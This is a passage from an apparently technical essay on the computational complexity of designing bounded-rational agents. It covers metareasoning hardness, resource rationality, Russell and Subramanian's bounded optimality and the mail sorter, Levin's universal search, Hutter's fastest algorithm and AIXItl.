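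Finding the best policy for this kind of problem is PSPACE-hard in general. The reduction starts from a game against chance, in which a player sets one variable of a logical formula, a random draw sets the next, and so on. The problem is to decide whether the player can make the formula true with probability at least 1/2. Each of the agent's tests represents a choice by the player, and the random answer represents the draw that follows. Each answer rules out the states that correspond to the parts of the formula now satisfied, so in the decisive case the agent can be certain of its state only if the whole formula is true.

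The problem is NP-hard even when the answers aren't random, because the agent has to find a small set of tests that together rule out every state except the true one. It remains NP-hard even when all the numbers involved are small. Once the agent has the answers, though, it can identify the state just by crossing out the states that are inconsistent with them.

Conitzer and Sandholm recommend looking for approximate methods, easy special cases, and exact methods that are usually fast. They do not regard their results as an argument against metareasoning. An agent could avoid metareasoning by following a fixed policy for choosing tests, but its designer would then have to choose the policy. A designer who needs the best policy faces the same hard problem.

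### Minds that are easy to run but hard to find

Rich and colleagues study the designer's problem directly, with evolution as the designer. Their starting point is a puzzle in cognitive science. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is intractable in general, yet people manage to act sensibly. Three theories answer that evolution has given people minds whose computations are always cheap:

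- According to resource rationality, people use heuristics (simple rules of thumb) that make the best trade-off between good decisions and the cost of thinking.
- According to the adaptive toolbox theory, which Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed, people have a collection of heuristics that work well enough in the environments where they use them.
- According to massive modularity, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each of which uses only a small part of the available information.

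Rich and colleagues asked how hard it would be to find a mind of each kind. Their architecture-adaptation problem starts from a set $S$ of situations, a set of actions, a function $p$ that gives the agent's internal representation of each situation, and a function $m$ that scores actions from 0 to 1. It also specifies a class of permitted architectures, a cost for each of them, and two thresholds. The task is to find a permitted architecture $C$ that satisfies

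$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} m(C(p(s)), s) \geq v_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{cost}(C) \leq d_{\max}$$

The average score must reach the value threshold $v_{\min}$, and the cost must not exceed the cost threshold $d_{\max}$. This requirement is weaker than bounded optimality because the architecture only has to meet these thresholds, even if a better one exists.

Rich and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for all three kinds of mind by reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. The input to Exact Cover by 3-Sets is a set and a list of triples of its elements, and the question is whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once.

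This problem can arise in the design of a mind. Suppose an animal has thirty kinds of predator. There are many signs it could watch for, such as smells and sounds, and each sign accompanies exactly three kinds of predator. The animal should flee if any predator is near and keep feeding if none is, but its brain can monitor only ten signs. If a predator gives none of those ten signs, the animal can't tell whether that predator is near, so it will make a mistake either when the predator is there or when it is safe to feed. To be right every time, the animal needs ten signs that cover all thirty predators. Since each sign covers only three, no two of the ten can overlap, so finding them means solving Exact Cover. Once the brain monitors the right signs, the decision is easy, because the animal just has to flee if it detects any of them.

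Installing a general optimiser, by contrast, is easy. A short program can go through all the combinations of actions and possible situations and pick the action with the highest expected utility. The same program works in every environment, so the designer doesn't have to study the environment. Rich and colleagues therefore conclude that adaptation is tractable for minds that are intractable to run, but not for minds that are tractable to run.

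This asymmetry depends on which uses of computation are counted. The comparison counts differences in resource use only among resource-rational architectures, and it does not penalise the general optimiser for its long computations. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, the optimiser's delays would lower its score. The general optimiser is easy to find, but it is usually a poor choice for a designer of bounded agents. The comparison still shows that a designer who insists on a well-adapted mind that uses few resources may face a much harder problem than the agent will.

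### How robust is the result?

The 2020 paper grew out of work on the adaptive toolbox. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) proved that finding a toolbox that suits its environment is NP-hard. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) then examined whether more favourable assumptions would make the problem easier.

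In their model, a heuristic is a list of rules of the form "if this event is present, take that action", with a default action if no rule applies. A toolbox combines heuristics with another list of rules that selects which one to use. With 40 possible events and 10 actions, there are about $6 \times 10^{86}$ possible toolboxes. The search problem is NP-hard even with a single heuristic and two actions. The number of toolboxes alone does not make the search hard, since some enormous sets have a structure that lets an algorithm search them quickly.

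Knowing that a good toolbox exists does not make the search easier, because toolboxes are easy to check. Suppose a fast method found a good toolbox whenever there was one. We could run it on any environment and check its output. If it failed to produce a good toolbox in the time allowed, we would know that none existed. The method would therefore also solve the original problem.

Slow environmental change does not make the problem easy either, even though evolution then only has to repair a toolbox that already works. We can build up any environment by adding one event, action or situation at a time. If every repair were easy, we could easily produce a toolbox for the complete environment by making a repair after each addition. Since producing that toolbox is NP-hard, some repairs must be hard too. A small change in the environment may require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, and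 a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

The paper also shows that the problem remains NP-hard for any fixed success rate above zero. This is less striking than it sounds, because if an agent has two actions and in each situation one of them works, it can succeed at least half the time by always taking the one that works more often. A success rate of 1 per cent can be hard to reach only if the agent has more than a hundred actions or faces some situations in which nothing works.

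### Has evolution already done the search?

Defenders of resource rationality reply that people do not have to do the search themselves. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human brain. They define a resource-rational heuristic as the one, among all the heuristics a brain can execute, that has the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of the time and mental resources it uses:

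$$h^\star = \mathrm{argmax}_{h} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\mathrm{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}] \right)$$

Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found good solutions to this problem for most decisions. A person can then rely on a simple rule. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles may take the second without looking at the remaining five, because it always pays between $5.50 and $9.75.

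Lieder and Griffiths accept that this process has limits. Since adaptation has limited resources too, they expect people's heuristics to be only roughly resource-rational, and they suggest people may need further heuristics to choose among these. Evolution also needs strong enough pressure over a long enough time, and it may not settle on the best mechanism if many perform almost equally well. They describe experiments in which people judge, for example, which way most of a set of dots are moving, and gather more evidence before answering than would maximise their rewards.

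Rich and colleagues (2019) object that appealing to evolution only moves the computational difficulty. Evolution is a randomised search through mutation and selection, and theorists generally believe that randomness does not make NP-hard problems tractable. Adding learning or cultural change does not remove this limit. They also reject luck as an explanation. If a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, we look for a reason it tends to land that way. Because environments change, evolution would also have to be lucky repeatedly.

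Examples of successful heuristics also leave open how hard it is to find one. People and dogs catch flying objects by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, so they don't need to calculate a trajectory. Its success explains why this heuristic is useful, but not how evolution or learning found it among the alternatives. Researchers also choose which tasks and environments to study, so their examples may not represent cognition as a whole.

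These arguments are strong against the claim that adaptation would produce good minds in any environment where they are possible. They are weaker against the claim that it did so in ours. NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every input, but human environments may not include the hard cases. The 2019 paper accepts this point and treats it as a research task, which is to identify the features of an environment that make adaptation tractable. (A similar question arises over a later argument by Iris van Rooij, one of the co-authors, and others that no tractable method can learn human-like AI.)

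Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution, in that it tends to present problems each can solve, but they say this is not yet an explanation. If they had to bet, they would say that evolution only partly configured people's strategies and left people able to configure their own.

A designer may also be able to avoid the hardness by allowing the agent somewhat more resources. In the predator example, suppose that ten signs with no overlap exist, but nobody can find them. The designer can instead pick the sign that covers the most predators not yet covered, and repeat until none are left. This method never needs more than 18 signs. A short search by the designer is therefore enough to let a brain that can monitor 18 signs act as well as the best brain that can monitor only ten. Asymptotic bounded optimality makes a similar allowance for extra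 resources.

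## Third view: the designer pays for the search once and can keep it small

Russell and Subramanian accept that finding the best way to make a decision can take more computation than the decision is worth. They reply that a designer can search for a good program once, before the agent starts work, instead of repeating the search for each decision. The agent then runs the program, so the agent, at least, avoids the regress of deciding how to decide.

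Suppose an hour of computing finds a method that saves one second on a certain kind of decision. If the agent makes only one such decision, the search wastes almost an hour. If it makes 10 million, the method saves nearly four months, and the search adds only 0.00036 seconds per decision. The time saved equals the search time after 3,600 decisions.

Philosophers have a similar reply to the regress, which Thorstad calls the way of indirection in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022). The reply is to judge an agent's behaviour by the deliberation that produced it, rather than each act by itself. On this view, a chess program can be the best one for its machine and still lose a game that a longer search would have won.

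Spreading the computation for one search over many decisions works only if the same program suits them. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that learns may have no stable best program if its memory is too small. It would have to keep rewriting itself as its program went out of date, and each rewrite would need a new search.

Spreading the search's computation over the agent's decisions also doesn't help much if the search is exponential. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices allows about 10<sup>30</sup> programs. If the designer tried them all for an agent that will make a trillion decisions, the search would still average about 10<sup>18</sup> programs per decision. The search itself has to be small, and the simplest way to keep it small is to choose a machine that can run only a few kinds of program.

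### A machine that runs procedures until the deadline

Russell and Subramanian analyse a machine that runs decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure $i$ has a running time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, the expected reward from the action it recommends. A program is an ordered list of procedures, which the machine runs in sequence on the same percept. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

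The agent's life consists of separate episodes, each ending with an action. The environment then resets to a random starting state, with the same probabilities every time, so the best program for a single episode is also the best for the agent's whole life. A signal announces the deadline, so the agent can always act in time. The paper leaves out deadlines without a signal, such as when a researcher keeps improving a manuscript and someone else might publish first.

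If the designer knows exactly when the deadline will be, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. A single procedure is also enough if there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$. The designer then picks the procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$.

A list of several procedures becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain, because a quick answer is insurance against an early deadline. The paper's example has three procedures:

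- The fast procedure has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- The medium procedure has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- The slow procedure has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. There are 15 ways to put one or more of these procedures in order, but the designer only has to consider the seven that run from lower to higher quality. If a procedure comes after a better one, the agent never uses its answer, so removing it loses nothing and lets later procedures finish sooner.

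| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Fast, medium | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Fast, slow | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Medium, slow | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fast, medium, slow | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.25 |

For example, the program "fast, medium" produces an answer of quality 0.2 at second 2 and one of quality 0.5 at second 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and after second 7 with probability 0.3. Adding the slow procedure to the end makes no difference, because it would finish at second 14, after the latest possible deadline.

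Four programs tie for the highest value, 0.25, so all four are bounded-optimal. The table also certifies them, since it covers every program that could do better.

### Finding the best list without trying them all

With $n$ procedures there are $2^n$ lists in order of quality, so a table like this one soon becomes too long. Russell and Subramanian avoid it with dynamic programming, which builds the best long lists out of the best short ones. Let $P_d(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$, and number the procedures in order of quality. Let $S(i,t)$ be the highest value of any list that ends with procedure $i$ finishing at time $t$. Then

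$$S(i,t) = \max_{k<i}\big[\,S(k,\,t-t_i) + (q_i-q_k)\,(1-P_d(t))\,\big]$$

Here $k$ is the procedure that comes just before $i$, with $k = 0$ and $q_0 = 0$ if there is none. Adding procedure $i$ raises the quality of the agent's answer from $q_k$ to $q_i$, but only if the deadline falls after $t$. In the example, the fast procedure contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The medium procedure then finishes at second 7 and adds (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25 again.

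If $L$ is the total running time of all the procedures, filling in the values of $S$ takes on the order of $n^2L$ steps. This is not polynomial in the size of the input, because $L$ can be enormous even when the running times have few digits. Measuring time in nanoseconds instead of seconds adds nine digits to each running time but multiplies $L$ by a billion. As with the newspaper company's delivery routes, the difficulty comes from large numbers, and rounding them gives a nearly optimal list in polynomial time.

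Russell and Subramanian report a lower bound by John Binder for algorithms that can learn about the deadline only by querying the value of $P_d$ at particular times. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries. This may be because different lists can finish at exponentially many different times, and a small irregularity in the distribution at one of those times could decide which list is best. Russell and Subramanian did not prove that the exact problem is NP-hard.

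Such irregularities do not arise when the distribution has a simple form. If the deadline is uniform over a period longer than $L$, the chance that it interrupts a procedure depends on how long the procedure runs but not on when it starts, so the algorithm doesn't need to keep track of time and finds the best list in about $n^2$ steps. The same bound holds for an exponential distribution, under which the deadline is equally likely to arrive in the next second however long the agent has waited. If the deadline is uniform over a shorter period, as in the example, finding the best list takes about $n^3$ steps.

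### The mail sorter

To see how much an optimal list gains in practice, Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. Each letter's deadline is the arrival of the next one, and missing it jams the machine. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a misdirected letter 0. The machine can also send a letter straight to a reject bin, which is worth at least as much as misdirecting it.

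The designer can choose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. In the simulation, a network that runs for $t$ seconds is assumed to read a postcode correctly with probability $1-e^{-0.9t}$, so accuracy is 59 per cent after one second, 93 per cent after three and 99 per cent after five.

The best list of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent at six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best. The gain required no extra hardware and came mainly from rejecting fewer letters, because a short network at the start of the list has usually produced an answer even if the next letter comes early. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. These figures depend on the assumed accuracy curve, but they show that the best program can be noticeably better than a sensible simple one.

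They also allow a more realistic estimate of how much computation the design takes. The 40 running times add up to 820 seconds, so dynamic programming needs at most about 1.4 million steps, whereas there are over a trillion lists. Working day and night at six letters a minute, the machine would sort about 3.15 million letters in a year. Averaged over the first year, the design therefore takes less than half a step per letter.

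### Learning the procedures

So far the designer has known the quality of every procedure. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn the procedures from examples. For each running time the machine allows, a learning algorithm searches for the best procedure that runs in that time and estimates its quality. The designer then puts the learned procedures in order as before.

There are two sources of error. A learned procedure may be worse than the best one with the same running time, by up to $\varepsilon$. The estimate of its quality may also be wrong, by up to $\varepsilon_q$ in either direction. If these bounds hold, the resulting program $l$ satisfies

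$$V(l_{\mathrm{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \leq \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$$

The term $\varepsilon_q$ appears twice because the designer may overrate the chosen list and underrate a better one. For example, if learned procedures are within 0.02 of the best and estimates are within 0.01, the program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04.

The bounds hold only with high probability, since the examples may be unrepresentative. The theorem says that if each learned procedure misses its quality bound with probability at most $\delta$, and each estimate misses its own with probability at most $\delta_q$, the chance of a larger shortfall is less than $m(\delta+\delta_q)$ for a best program with $m$ procedures. (A safer choice for $m$ is the number of procedures learned, because the designer might choose any of them.)

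The result is attractive because the designer does not need to know why some actions work better than others. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) calls this agnostic learning. The learner assumes nothing about the process that produced the examples, and aims to predict almost as well as the best rule in a given class. If the best rule is right 80 per cent of the time, a learner that is right 79 per cent of the time has done well.

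### The hidden cost of fitting the best rule

The theorem guarantees that a moderate number of examples is enough, but it does not limit the computation needed to find the best rule for those examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class of all polynomial-size circuits, but the method that achieves this takes exponential time. These circuits can express every rule computable in polynomial time.

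Kearns and colleagues showed that the problem arises even for conjunctions, which are among the simplest rules. Suppose a factory runs 50 tests on each product and wants a rule of the form "ship the product if it passes tests 3, 17 and 42". A product is good if it fails at most one test, so every faulty product fails at least two. Suppose also that, for every test, the examples include one good product that fails only that test.

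Adding a test to the rule catches every faulty product that fails it, but also rejects one good product. If faulty products are common enough in the examples, missing one faulty product is worse than rejecting one good product for every test. The best rule then uses the smallest set of tests that catches every faulty product. Finding this set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A fast learning algorithm for conjunctions would solve it, so none exists unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

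The factory already knows exactly which products are good, so the only difficulty is finding the best short rule. A designer who fully understands the environment can face the same problem when the agent's machine is too small to run the true rule.

Accepting a less accurate program may not make the search easier. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) studied linear rules, which add up a weight for each feature that is present and answer "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. A single artificial neuron can work this way. They proved that even when some conjunction is right on 99 per cent of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear rule that is right on 51 per cent, which is just above the 50 per cent that always giving the more common answer guarantees.

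These results apply to learners that must produce a rule of a specific form. A learner that can output any program might do better, and Servedio describes a method for conjunctions whose running time is exponential only in roughly the square root of the number of features. The designer of a bounded agent has only some of this freedom, because the learned procedure must still run in the time allowed.

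Some classes of rules are easy to fit. Kearns and colleagues gave a fast method for step functions, which divide the range of a single measurement, such as temperature, into intervals and assign one answer to each. But Servedio lists only a few classes that can be agnostically learned in polynomial time whatever the distribution of examples.

Extra examples can sometimes reduce the computation. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) constructed a learning problem around a logical formula with $n$ variables in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. Each informative example shows the formula and one bit of an encoded solution to it. A single example determines all the other bits, but the learner has to solve the formula to find them. With a number of examples proportional to $n$, the learner sees most of the encoded solution and can predict accurately without solving the formula.

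Blanc and colleagues proved that if NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms, no fast learner can succeed with only about $\log n$ examples, whatever form its rule takes. They also derived a sharper bound from a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the hypothesis no longer supports that bound. A designer with plenty of data may therefore avoid a search that would be infeasible with little data.

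### Allowing a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian also make the designer's task easier by relaxing the standard. Computer scientists usually compare sorting algorithms by whether the number of steps grows as $n \log n$ or as $n^2$, and ignore constant factors, such as one program taking twice as long as another. Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) makes the same allowance for agents.

The definition requires a measure of how complex an environment is, such as the number of cities on a delivery route. Let $V^*_n(l, M)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$ in the set $\mathbf{E}$, and let $kM$ be a version of $M$ that is $k$ times faster. Program $l$ is ABO in the worst case if

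$$\exists k, n_0\ \ \forall l'\ \ \forall n > n_0:\quad V^*_n(l, kM) \geq V^*_n(l', M)$$

In words, there is a fixed speed-up $k$ with which the program does at least as well as every rival on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. A version for memory gives the program $k$ times more memory instead. An average-case version drops the condition on complexity and compares expected values:

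$$\exists k\ \ \forall l':\quad V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \geq V(l', M, \mathbf{E})$$

The definition uses a machine that is $k$ times faster rather than giving the program $k$ times longer, because an agent program controls its own running time and might stop at a different point if it had more time.

If a program's only task is to solve a problem correctly and as fast as possible, it is ABO exactly when its running time is within a constant factor of the best possible. To sort a million items in the same time as a program that takes $n \log_2 n$ steps, a program that takes $n^2$ steps needs a machine about 50,000 times faster. This factor grows with the length of the list, so no fixed $k$ is enough and the slower program is not ABO.

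This standard can make the search much smaller, because the designer no longer has to choose between programs that differ by a constant factor. Russell and Subramanian also suggest that a good design will stay good across a fairly wide range of machine speeds. This would not hold for a machine so small that a slight change in speed alters the best design, or one so powerful that it can compute the perfect action in time.

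### One program for every deadline

A program that suits one pattern of deadlines may do badly under another. With a faster machine, the designer can use a single program for all of them. This program runs a series of other programs in turn, each the best for a fixed deadline twice as long as the one before. In the example with three procedures, the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The best program for 1 second does nothing, the best for 2 and for 4 seconds runs the fast procedure, and the best for 8 seconds runs the slow one.

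On a machine four times faster, the combined program reaches quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, "fast, medium" reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds. The combined program's answer is never worse at any time, so it does at least as well whatever the distribution of deadlines.

The factor of four covers two kinds of waste, each up to a factor of two. The current program may be designed for a deadline almost twice as long as the actual one, and the earlier programs in the series together take almost as long as the current one.

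Russell and Subramanian call such a program universally ABO. In the mail sorter, their universal program ran on a machine four times faster and had higher throughput and accuracy than the best list on the original machine for every arrival distribution they tried. On the original machine in the three-procedure example, however, the universal program scores only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program.

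A schedule that repeatedly restarts a procedure with a longer time limit cannot have a worst-case factor below four. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that only schedules that double the time limit at each step achieve four. A designer who knows the distribution of deadlines can improve the average factor to about 2.77 by choosing the right starting length, while keeping the worst case at four. If the designer knows the exact deadline, the factor can be two, but a tiny error in the prediction can bring it back to almost four.

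The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops when the signal arrives. If delay instead lowers utility at a fixed rate, the designer has to supply a target quality, equal to what a program that is ABO for that rate would achieve, and the universal program stops when it reaches the target. The designer therefore doesn't have to build a separate program for each rate, but still has to work out how good an answer to expect.

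Larger agents need a way to combine programs. In a system that first recognises speech and then plans a reply, the designer must divide the available time between the two parts. Russell and Subramanian cite a result that dividing the time takes computation proportional to the number of parts, if the parts form a tree in which each has a limited number of branches. The designer can solve the problem for known deadlines and then use the doubling construction for unknown ones.

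### How much the allowance hides

The factor of four applies when each program in the series is the best for its deadline. If the programs are only ABO, and one of them needs a machine 1,000 times faster, the guarantee for the universal program requires a machine 4,000 times faster. The proof also requires these factors to have a maximum, but the factors for an infinite series of programs may not have one.

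The definition sets no limit on $k$. A chess program that maximises its expected score but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long is ABO in the average-case sense, because on a machine 10<sup>50</sup> times faster it would choose the best move in time. Russell and Subramanian recognise this and say they would be satisfied with an ABO program "unless $k$ were enormous". In the worst-case version, $n_0$ can be impractically large too. Szeider calculated, for example, that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm beats exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to store.

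For some tasks, no constant is large enough. Blum's speed-up theorem describes functions for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by more than any constant factor. An agent rewarded for computing such a function quickly has no ABO program, and therefore no universal ABO program.

Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for richer classes of programs. Their mail sorter cannot check the first network's answer and skip the others if that answer is clear enough. If a program can choose its next step based on earlier results, its designer can face the test-selection problem that Conitzer and Sandholm proved NP-hard. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of the best designs to be obscure and learning to play a large part in finding them. They therefore expect research to focus more on whether learning converges to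 an optimal program than on what that program looks like.

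## Fourth view: a universal search comes close to the best program without identifying it

A designer may not need to know which program is best. A universal search runs every program at once and uses the first answer that passes a test. The search is easy to write down and takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the task, but that constant can be very large.

### Levin's search

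Leonid Levin published the idea of universal search in 1973. Suppose we want to split a large number into its two prime factors. We can check an answer quickly by multiplying. Levin's search runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time, and a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth. Whenever a program outputs two numbers greater than 1, the search multiplies them, and it stops when the product equals the original number.

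The shares must add up to at most 1. If every string of bits were a program, the two 1-bit programs would already use all the time. The search therefore needs a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at 1 or below. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) also describes a simpler version. It numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on, so program 1 gets every second step and program 2 every fourth.

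Now suppose that program $p$ finds the factors in $T_p$ steps, including the check. On average it gets one step out of every $2^{\ell(p)}$, so the whole search finishes within about

$$2^{\ell(p)} \times T_p$$

steps. This bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so it holds for the fastest one. For a 100-bit program, the factor is $2^{100}$, or about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. If the program needs a thousandth of a second, the search may need $4 \times 10^{19}$ years, about 3 billion times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text.

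But the factor does not grow with input size. If P equals NP, some program finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. Levin's search then does the same, even if nobody identifies that program.

*How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) describes the search as trying answers in order of a quantity called Kt. The Kt of an answer is the smallest value of $\ell(p) + \log_2 T$ over all programs $p$ that produce it in $T$ steps. Since $2^{\ell(p) + \log_2 T} = 2^{\ell(p)} \times T$, Kt is the search time on a logarithmic scale. Kt measures the difficulty of a single instance, which complexity classes cannot do.

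### Why the answer must be checkable

Without a check, the search would accept the first program that printed any two numbers. A designer who can evaluate $V$ quickly can use Levin's search to look for a program that reaches value $k$, because evaluating $V$ provides the check. There is no comparable check for whether a program is the best, so a search for the best program would have no way to determine when to stop.

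Even the first question can be slow to answer when the environment is random. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin's search to such tasks and notes that the original assumes a fast way to verify an agent's policy. Suppose a designer wants a chess program that wins 51 per cent of its games against an opponent, and many candidates win 50 per cent. A difference of one percentage point equals two standard errors only after about 10,000 games, and the search would have to play that many games with every serious candidate.

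### Searching for proofs instead of answers

Hutter's algorithm removes the need to check each answer by looking for proofs about programs. The designer supplies a program that performs the task correctly but perhaps slowly, or a formal specification of the task. The algorithm then divides its time among three activities:

- It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all the proofs in a fixed formal system. When a proof shows that some program always gives the same output as the original and never exceeds a certain time bound, the algorithm adds the program and its bound to a list.
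- It spends another 10 per cent calculating what these time bounds are for the current input.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running the program with the lowest bound so far. It allows 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a faster program between runs if it has found one.

For any program $p$ with such a proof, let $t_p(x)$ be its time bound on input $x$, and let $\tau_p(x)$ be the time needed to calculate that bound. Hutter proved that the algorithm finishes within

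$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\tau_p(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input. The 5 comes from the doubling. As in Russell and Subramanian's universal program, restarting with doubled limits can waste a factor of four, and the runs get only four-fifths of the time, so the total factor is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

Suppose, for example, that an undiscovered method can multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers in $n^2 \log n$ steps. If the method has a proof of correctness and an easily calculated time bound, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large tables in about five times as many steps.

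The additive constant $c_p$ includes the search time. It is roughly $40 \times 2^{m+1} \times m^2$, where $m$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a short sentence, this is around $10^{309}$ steps. The list of proved programs does not depend on the input, so the algorithm can save it and run the search only once, but even one search of that length is infeasible.

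Hutter's algorithm also considers only programs that its formal system can prove correct, so it may exclude faster ones. This restriction is how it avoids conflict with Blum's speed-up theorem, under which some tasks have no fastest program.

Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out a further limit on certification. The algorithm gives correct answers only if the formal system never proves a false claim that two programs are equivalent. A proof of the algorithm's correctness within the same system would therefore prove that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A designer who trusts the axioms has good reason to trust the algorithm, but cannot use those axioms to prove it correct.

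### Is there a best kind of certificate?

If no assignment satisfies a formula, Levin's search runs forever instead of reporting that no solution exists. To show that there is none, we need a proof that the formula's negation is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment. If an algorithm can evaluate $V$ in polynomial time, we can also write a designer's claim that no program scores higher than $k$ as a tautology.

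*Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) gives the standard definitions. A proof system for tautologies is a polynomial-time function whose outputs are exactly the tautologies, and any input that produces a formula is a proof of that formula. The system is optimal if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. It is p-optimal if a polynomial-time algorithm can also translate proofs from any other system into it.

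Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved in 1989 that a p-optimal proof system exists if and only if there is an optimal algorithm for recognising tautologies (as stated in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, 2021). An algorithm is optimal here if, on tautologies, it is at most polynomially slower than any other correct algorithm.

One direction uses Levin's search to find proofs in a given p-optimal proof system. If a rival algorithm recognises a tautology, the record of its run is a kind of proof, and a short program can translate that record into a proof in the p-optimal system. Levin's search includes this program, so it is at most polynomially slower than the rival.

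For the other direction, we start with an optimal algorithm and any proof system Q. For each length $n$, we write a formula stating that Q's proofs of length $n$ prove only tautologies. Some correct algorithm quickly recognises these formulas by their form, so the optimal algorithm must accept them in polynomial time. We then build a new system in which a proof consists of a proof in some system Q and a record of the optimal algorithm accepting the formula for Q's proofs of that length. Since this works for every Q, the new system is p-optimal.

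Nobody knows whether such systems exist. According to *Upward Translation of Optimal and P-Optimal Proof Systems in the Boolean Hierarchy* (2023), Krajíček and Pudlák showed that a p-optimal system exists if E = NE, the counterpart of P = NP for exponential running times. Hirsch and Itsykson report in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (2009) that many researchers expect that none exist. If none do, then whatever standard format designers chose for proofs of tautologies, another format would give far shorter proofs of some of them.

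Hirsch and Itsykson also proved that an optimal algorithm exists if it may use randomness and accept a small proportion of formulas that are not tautologies. A designer who can tolerate a few false certificates therefore avoids this particular obstacle.

### AIXItl: agents that must not overrate themselves

An agent's action is harder to check than a pair of factors, because its consequences may appear much later. Hutter's solution, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is AIXItl, a computable version of the uncomputable agent AIXI. The letters $t$ and $l$ are the limits on the programs it competes with, which take at most $t$ steps per decision and are at most $l$ bits long.

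At each decision, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward it would go on to earn. AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. By itself this rule would favour exaggeration, since a useless program could print an estimate of a billion. AIXItl therefore admits only programs with a proof that they are "valid approximations". If $w_k$ is the program's estimate at decision $k$ and $V_k$ is its true expected reward, the proof must show that

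$$w_k \leq V_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and every possible history.}$$

The expected reward here is an average over AIXI's weighted collection of environments. No program can compute it exactly, but one can approximate it from below by working through possible environments for a fixed time and adding up the weighted rewards found so far. Since rewards are never negative, this total can't exceed the true value. Programs of this kind with more time come closer to the best attainable value.

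AIXItl first generates every string of a chosen length $l_P$ and keeps those that are proofs that some program is a valid approximation. This takes on the order of $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ steps. It then discards programs longer than $l$ bits and runs the rest at every decision, which takes up to about $2^l \times t$ steps. If a program exceeds the time limit, AIXItl sets that program's estimate to 0.

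The proof certifies a minimum value for one program, without comparing it with any other. Suppose one chess program would win 80 per cent of its games but can justify an estimate of only 10 per cent, while another would win 40 per cent and can justify 30. AIXItl follows the second. Its optimality theorem guarantees that its own justified estimate is always at least as high as that of any program with a short enough proof. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges that some programs may act well but take far too long to justify their actions. It also points out that AIXItl may change programs in the middle of a task, and a chess player often finds it hard to continue someone else's strategy.

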